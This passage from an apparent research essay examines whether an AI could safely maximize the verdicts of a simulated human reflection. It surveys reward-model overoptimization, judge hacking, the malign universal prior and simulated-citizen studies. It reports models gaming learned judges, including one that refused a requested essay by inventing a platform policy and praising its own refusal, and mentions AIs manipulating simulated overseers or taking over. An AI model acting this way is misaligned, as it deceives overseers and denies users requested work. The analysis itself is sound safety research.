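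The AI's behaviour can affect the number without affecting anyone's thinking. The participant who wanted to keep the AI out distinguished the value the AI is supposed to control from the people who define that value, whom it must not control. Sealed residents could write a program and stop deliberating, and the program would then model the AI and the city and return the number. This is nearly the same as the sealed panel with its utility function, and it has the same weakness, because nobody can correct the program when the AI finds a flaw in it.

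Another commenter suggested that Christiano saw this separation as a safety rule that the simulated people could drop once they understood enough theory. They might then simulate part of the AI to see what it would do with each draft of their utility function. In the commuting example, they would see that their draft led to the dormitories and rewrite it before anyone built them.

Christiano hoped the simulated people would have closer control over the AI. They could encourage it to replace itself with a different kind of agent by choosing which behaviour earned a high number. They could also watch it reason about them while they decided what number to return. With a computer of unlimited speed, they could run the AI in full, while it could only estimate what they would do. If it planned to refuse work to get an easier goal, they could read that reasoning and set the number accordingly.

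A commenter described the arrangement as a trade. The AI can change the real world but optimizes only for a number set by people in a hypothetical world. Those people care about the real world but can affect it only through the number, so they give the AI a high number if it improves the real world. This requires no deception, but the people have to understand the AI well enough to know what it will do in return.

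Testing a draft of the function has its own risk, because the residents have to look at plans the AI has optimized. They will spot the dormitories immediately. But after a hundred revisions, they will see nothing wrong with the top plan, either because the function is now good or because the plan exploits something they can't see. They are still better off than residents who must rate whatever the AI submits, because they can study a plan in parts or have a copy of one resident read it first, and they can abandon the test if the copy starts to behave strangely.

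The two protections therefore conflict. Residents who never look at the AI are safe from it but can't check whether their function will withstand the search applied to it. Looking at the AI lets them fix more mistakes but also gives it more ways to affect them. Starting sealed and studying the AI later, as Christiano proposed, seems a reasonable compromise if the residents can tell when they are ready. If they misjudge this, anyone outside would have trouble noticing or undoing the mistake.

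### When the AI can only predict the reflection

So far we have assumed that the AI knows what the residents would do. A real AI would have to act on its estimate U, and Christiano relied on the AI being able to reason about the reflection at least as well as people can.

The critic who imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash challenged this assumption. Even if the data contained only 300 bits of information, recovering them from the hash would mean trying about 10^90 possibilities. Until the AI recovers them, it can't tell whether T ranks torture above a free concert, so U is about the same for every plan and maximizing it gives no guidance.

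Such an AI might still act, because more computing power would help it find out what T specifies. One commenter worried that it might use up the universe to get enough. Others pointed out that it would have no moral guidance in the meantime. Another participant was less worried, and expected that an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would serve its goal would also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This participant thought the AI would more likely fail to do anything at all with a realistic amount of computing power.

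One reply to the hash objection was that the AI needn't work everything out from the definition, because it could notice that people predict one another well and then borrow their models or ask them. The critic answered that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow anything, and questioned what it could ask people when nobody knows how to define torture formally. The designers could tell the AI whose brain the hash came from, but it would need a reason to trust them about a mathematical fact it can't check.

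Nobody has proposed hashing the data in practice, and unhashed brain data would give an AI more usable information. The critic still thought it implausible that the AI could model a person from such data with the computing power it was likely to have at first. Christiano later described this as a basic concern about his 2012 definition.

Christiano then outlined a version with easier predictions. The AI would mostly have to predict people who live in the real world under its protection and say what they want their future to be like. They could continue the reflection by passing decisions on to their later selves. His questioner objected that a long chain of such decisions might lead to people in a very improbable future, whom the AI has had no reason to learn to predict. Christiano answered that he had in mind people very similar to those who would actually exist.

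That version also tries to remove the AI's incentive to manipulate the people it consults, by separating them from the outcomes it pursues. But Christiano worried that people might look for signs that a possible future was their own and rate it highly for that reason. If they were satisfied with any future they found themselves in, the AI would have no reason to gather resources on their behalf. He thought it might be impossible to restore that reason without also restoring the incentive to manipulate them.

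### What counts as an approximate prediction

If the AI can't predict the reflection exactly, the designers need to say which inexact predictions are good enough. A researcher who discussed the proposal with Christiano doubted that the designers could do this without first finding another way to specify the goal.

Suppose the sealed panel writes a utility function a million characters long. A prediction with only one wrong character could still rank the worst city first, if that character is a minus sign where the panel wrote a plus. Another prediction could use completely different words and rank every plan correctly. Counting matching characters is therefore a poor measure of accuracy. Measuring how much value the city loses by acting on the prediction would be better, but this requires a measure of value, which the reflection was supposed to provide.

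Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need to predict the text, because it can choose actions by their expected score. If it considers 10,000 functions equally likely, and 9,900 of them give a very low score to flooding the old town, it has good reason not to do so, even though it doesn't know which function is the real one.

This avoids the problem of the minus sign, but the AI still needs sensible probabilities for the 10,000 functions. T is a mathematical fact, so the AI is uncertain only because it can't finish the calculation. People can roughly estimate probabilities for some facts of this kind. For example, a 10% chance that some very distant decimal digit of pi is a 7 seems reasonable because the digits calculated so far are spread evenly, but there is no comparable record of finished centuries of reflection. The other researcher suspected that, for fundamental reasons in the theory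 of computation, training an AI to maximize arbitrary goals defined in symbols was infeasible.

Even the best possible predictor may be a poor target for optimization. In the same exchange, Christiano pointed out that a model trained to predict scores can be as good as any efficient method allows and still be inaccurate, because no efficient method can tell some good outputs from bad ones. For example, a program can be easy to scramble but practically impossible to unscramble. Suppose the residents would rate a plan 90 if its traffic software is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, and one ordinary plan in a thousand has harmful software. If the software is scrambled and the predictor can't read it, it predicts 89.91 for every ordinary plan, which is right on average.

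Now suppose the machine can write the software itself. A harmful program is slightly cheaper, and the predictor adds half a point for the saving because price had nothing to do with harm in ordinary plans. The harmful plan scores 90.41 and wins. Although the predictor was built to estimate the residents' verdict, the machine was trained only to get high estimates, whether or not the residents would approve. With their unlimited computer, the residents would have unscrambled the program and rejected the plan.

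Sealing the panel prevents a scrambled program or a persuasive appendix from misleading it. Prediction can undo some of this protection, because the AI's estimate of the panel can be wrong about either one. Better estimates would reduce this error.

### A manipulated model of the person

A different kind of interference could begin before the residents deliberate, if the designers use a universal prior to work out who the residents are. A universal prior assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced some data, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. This is one way to formalize choosing the simplest model that fits a person's recorded behaviour.

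In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu explains why the Solomonoff prior, the best-known prior of this kind, might be open to manipulation. Some short programs describe whole universes with simple laws, where intelligent beings may evolve. Those beings might work out that someone elsewhere is using the prior to make important decisions. They might then make their universe output correct predictions until a distorted one would serve their purposes.

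Suppose the direct description of a resident is 30 bits longer than a program containing such beings, and both match the recorded behaviour perfectly. The beings' program then gets about a billion times as much weight. It could reproduce the resident accurately for as long as there are records, then change the resident's conclusions once the simulated reflection begins. Sealing the panel against the city's machine would not prevent this, because the false resident would already be on the panel.

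Christiano, who made the original argument, guessed that programs of this kind might start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight among programs that do anything interesting. One critic objected that beings inside a program can't see which part of their world counts as the program's output, so they couldn't control the prediction precisely. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano admitted his original account was unclear and retold it as a story about an extremely long-lived civilization.

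*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether beings inside a program could simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, since no computer can calculate it exactly. A commenter there replies that people often find much more efficient ways to solve a problem than the obvious one, so the beings might understand the prior well enough to influence it without being able to compute it. It remains disputed whether they could influence it precisely enough to replace a particular person. Designers who specify the person without a universal prior would avoid this version of the problem, but they would still need a rule for choosing among models that fit the same records and give different predictions for the next three centuries.

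## What happened when models of human judgement were optimized against

Nobody has run an idealized reflection or built a machine to maximize its verdicts, so the evidence comes from cruder stand-ins for human judgement. Researchers have used these in both of the ways open to the city. Some have asked language models to answer as particular people would, then compared the answers with what those people actually said. Others have trained AI systems to get high scores from a learned judge, then checked whether the results were good.

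### How well language models reproduce people's answers

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a language model one person's interview and survey answers, leaving out the answers to the questions being tested, and had it answer those questions as that person. The study's latest revision uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

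Two weeks later, the participants retook the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated 79.5% of their answers. The simulations matched 72.8% of the original answers. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and race, matched 60.4%, hardly better than the 59.3% matched by giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulations and the participants' own consistency.

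In economic games, where participants decided, for instance, how much money to share with someone else, the simulations did slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28. The simulated people's choices were too close to the ones that maximize earnings. In the experiments, the simulated effects were typically about five times as large as the real ones. It seems easier to reproduce what people say about their values than what they do when money is at stake.

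Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using entirely new studies. They built language-model simulations of real people, called digital twins, from each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. In 19 studies with 1,784 participants, they compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

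A model can score well on this measure of accuracy without telling people apart. Suppose a third of the city's residents rate a tram network 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, a third rate it 5 and a third rate it 6. A model that always answers 5 would have an accuracy of 0.89. In the real studies, the correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20. Averages over all the twins were no more accurate than a poll of about ten people.

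These two projects are hard to compare because Park's team used a newer model, added interviews and tested familiar survey questions, but Park and colleagues repeated one of the other team's checks. Their fullest simulations agreed with the person they represented 73% of the time, and with a generic simulation given no information about the person 64% of the time. Demographic simulations agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time. Richer information seems to make a simulation more like the individual.

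A panel might only need to get the population right. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicted answers to opinion surveys. About 6% of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real ones, and the system got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time. However, these surveys belonged to families that the system had seen in training.

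Without that advantage, the results can be much worse. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put eight policy questions from national surveys to 640 simulated South Koreans. Within demographic groups, the simulated share choosing a position differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulation matched the direction in 49 and reversed it in 51. The simulated people were also too alike. On the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for real people.

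The team tried six language models, and the best was off by 23 points. If accuracy depends on having surveys about similar questions, that is a problem for simulated reflection, since nobody has surveyed people who have spent a century thinking.

### Simulated deliberation

The Korean study is also the closest existing parallel to the city's panel, because its simulated citizens went on to debate. Six of them, three on each side of a question, spoke once in each of three rounds after reading everything said so far. Between 35 and 50% changed sides. The discussions looked good by the standards political scientists use for real ones. Participants were respectful, answered one another more as the debate went on, and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave.

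Jang and colleagues then ran the same agents with each one able to see only its own earlier remarks. In five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same positions as before, so hearing other agents' arguments had made little difference to the overall outcome, though it did affect some individual groups. On six of seven questions, groups also ended up with similar positions whether they began evenly split or unanimous for either side, and sometimes a majority ended up holding a view that nobody had held at the start. But far fewer agents changed sides when a single line restated each agent's initial position.

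The team also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll, in which a panel of South Koreans learned about and discussed the construction of two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar failure with American partisans. The partisans simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile to the opposing party after reading balanced information, whereas real people in such polls become less hostile.

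These results matter more for the panel than the survey scores do. A simulated debate can apparently settle on a conclusion the underlying language model was already biased towards, and produce plenty of good-sounding reasons for it. The median of many runs would be biased in the same way. The debates lasted only three rounds, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, so better simulations may well be possible. For now, even someone who only consults such a panel should expect substantial errors about how people change their minds.

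### A gold judge and its learned copy

Most experiments on optimizing against models of human judgement use reward models, which predict people's ratings. Measuring the effects of increasingly strong optimization would take an enormous number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and it produced 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored them.

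In the notation for simulated reflection, the gold judge is T and the copy is U. The experiment has no equivalent of V, so it measures only the effect of estimation error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that real human ratings may also differ from what people actually want.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n answers and keeps the one that the copy rates highest. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model so that highly rated answers become more likely. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the copy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. The gold score then closely followed

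R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how much the search helps at first, and β how quickly the copy's errors undo the benefit. Both depend on the copy and the method. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

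Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of ten answers improves the gold score by 0.90, and the best of a thousand improves it by 1.25, which is close to the peak. The best of ten million improves it by only 0.86, slightly less than the best of ten. The whole benefit would disappear at about 200 billion draws.

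Larger copies withstood optimization better, because β fell steadily as the copy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the copies did little better than chance. The size of the language model under training made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

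Independent, normally distributed errors could not have produced this decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the shift to unfamiliar answers. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a copy may learn to reward length far beyond the point where it helps.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also calculates the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the copy during optimization. Under some simplifying assumptions, k rounds of retraining add βd log k to the final gold score. This remedy needs a judge who can evaluate the new, stranger answers, and the city has no finished reflection to consult for that.

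Later studies found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of comparison data to the law. Their version accounts for 97 to 99% of the variation in results for a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and copies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Anyone who has a gold judge to measure with can therefore predict the damage from a copy's errors quite well.

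### Stopping before the decline

If true value rises before it falls, designers could try to stop optimizing before the fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) work out when to stop. They first measured how common the decline is in small artificial worlds, such as grids in which an agent has to reach a corner. They gave agents proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts, and gradually increased the strength of optimization. True reward eventually fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, so an imperfect proxy does not always lead to harm, at least in worlds this simple.

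Their explanation is geometric, and a fenced field can illustrate it. Each point in the field stands for one way the agent could behave. The proxy rises fastest to the east, and true value rises fastest to the north-east, 45° away. The agent starts in the middle and walks east. Each metre raises the proxy by one unit and true value by 0.71, so both improve until the agent reaches the fence.

The agent can then raise the proxy further only by following the fence. Each metre adds 0.5 to the proxy whether the fence runs 60° north or 60° south of east, but true value rises by 0.97 in the first case and falls by 0.26 in the second. An agent that sees only the proxy can't tell these cases apart. As optimization continues, the agent meets more fences, and each one turns it further from its original direction, which makes a decline in true value more likely.

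So if the designers know that the angle between the proxy and true value is at most θ, the agent should stop once the proxy's gain per metre falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. With θ = 45°, the limit is 0.71 of the steepest possible gain, so the agent stops at the fence in both cases. It avoids the loss in one but gives up a large improvement in the other.

The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but following it lost an average of 10 to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule also fails if the angle is larger than the designers believed, and the result can then be as bad as with no rule. As with a quantilizer, the guarantee requires an estimate of how wrong the ratings are.

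### Training against language-model judges

Since 2022, developers have increasingly used ordinary language models as judges, and some of the latest experiments test whether these stand up to training better than reward models do. School mathematics makes a convenient test because everybody can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models to solve such problems, using rewards from judges that saw each proposed solution but not the correct answer. With a model of half a billion parameters and three judges from the same family, the results were:

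| Size of judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted after 100–150 steps | Test problems solved, before and after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33%, then 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33%, then 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33%, then 33% |

The larger judges clearly did better, but training roughly tripled the error rate of even the largest judge. The wrong answers this judge accepted could look ordinary. One solution correctly calculates that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

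Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval didn't detectably help this small model either, so the judge may not be the cause of the flat 33% in the last row. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by about 5 percentage points when Wang rewarded correct answers, but made no detectable progress when rewarded for any judge's approval.

A judge's size only roughly predicts how easily it will be fooled. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different developers, ended up accepting between 47 and 89% of the small model's wrong answers. The experiment included only 12 combinations of judge and model, too few to establish whether a judge's advantage over the model it supervises matters more than its own accuracy. One planned comparison suggests otherwise, since the judge with the larger advantage was fooled three and a half times sooner.

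A flaw in a judge does no harm if the model in training never comes across it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict whether it will, from how often the model already produces answers that trigger the flaw and how often the judge accepts them. In one case the estimate was below 0.17 rewarded answers per training step, or at most about 50 over 300 steps. A specially engineered judge had been exploited with about 300 such answers, so the researchers did not consider the weaker case worth a training run. A weak search may therefore miss rare flaws.

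### Measuring the same judge both ways

To test the claim about passive and optimized use most directly, researchers would measure how well a simulation of particular people reproduces their answers, train an AI to maximize the simulation's ratings, and then ask the same people what they think of the AI's outputs. No published study appears to have done this.

*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user, trained on human conversations, that other AI systems can practise with. It evaluates the simulator both on its resemblance to people and on how well systems trained with it perform with other users. Those systems did better with all nine unfamiliar users in the test than systems that had practised with GPT-5.5. This suggests that making a simulation more lifelike can also make it a better target for optimization. But the nine users were language models too, so they may share the simulator's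 mistakes.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match, although it studied judges instead of simulated people. The researchers used the language model gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge and trained smaller models to copy its scores. They measured how well each copy agreed with the gold judge on 738 ordinary examples, then trained other language models to get high scores from the copy. Some copies gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first, and most of these had learned from the gold judge's own written reasoning.

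| Copy of the gold judge | Agreement on ordinary answers (100 is perfect) | Gold judge's score for the models trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls as training continues |
| The same, with written criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls as training continues |
| 8 billion, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Falls as training continues |
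| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Becomes very high |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Becomes very high |

Agreement on ordinary answers barely predicted what would happen in training. Two copies that scored 85.9 and 86.0 led to opposite results, and the copy with the highest agreement was among the failures. Among the copies that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the decline and reached a higher peak, but none prevented the decline, and neither did a KL penalty.

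When the researchers read the answers, they found that the trained models had learned to trick the gold judge, so the very high scores don't show that reasoning solves the problem. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, one model refused, claiming that the platform's policy forbade such essays. It made up the text of that policy and added an assessment praising its own refusal. The researchers checked more than 100 of this model's answers, and all of them used the same strategy.

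The trick worked on judges that were not used in training. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against it, without success. They also entered the model in a public test where GPT-4.1 compares answers. In creative writing, the model beat the reference system, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above much more capable models. The trick worked on judges far stronger than the model itself, which had only 8 billion parameters.

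This is close to what Yudkowsky predicts when an AI's estimate of its target improves. With the copies that did not reason, training exploited their estimation errors. The copies that had learned the gold judge's reasoning were similar enough to it that whatever fooled them also fooled the gold judge, so training exploited the gold judge's own flaws. Those flaws correspond to definition errors, because the gold judge gave high ratings to responses that invented a rule against writing the requested essay, which would not satisfy anyone who wanted one.

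### What carries over to a simulated reflection

A machine that maximized the ratings of the city's panel would resemble these experiments in two ways. The panel would be an approximation learned from limited records of real people, and the machine would search for whatever the panel rated highest. Even if the panel agreed well with people on ordinary questions, that would be weak evidence that its top-rated plan was good.

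The experiments involve far less deliberation than a century of reflection. The most thoughtful judges in the study by Liu and colleagues wrote about 980 tokens, or short pieces of text, before giving a score. Cutting this to about 200 or 40 tokens lowered their agreement with the gold judge from 89 to 86 and 80 respectively, and models trained against them generally did worse by the gold judge's standard. More thought therefore helped over this small range, but that may not hold over a century, in which early mistakes could also build on one another.

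These judges also could not correct themselves. They stayed fixed during training and assessed each answer separately, so they could not detect that one model was refusing every request in the same way. Simulated residents who reviewed thousands of plans might soon become suspicious of a recurring trick, so the experiments may overstate how dangerous optimized use would be with a good panel. The Korean debates are a reason for caution about this, however, because participants appeared to reconsider their views while hardly being influenced by one another.

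A stronger optimizer, however, could exploit a judge's errors more effectively than the ones in these experiments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge, and warned that their curves might not hold once models could. By 2026 a small model was doing something very similar, although it may not have understood why its answers worked. Reinforcement learning had made those answers more common because they scored well. A much more capable machine could look for flaws deliberately, and it would be choosing plans for a city instead of answers to an essay question.

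The experimenters also had an independent check in each case, such as the correct answer to a sum, a gold judge or their own reading of the essays, so they knew something had gone wrong while the scores were still rising. The city's officials could recognize an absurd plan in the same way, but they could not easily check a plan that seemed strange only because the panel had thought about it for a century longer than they had.
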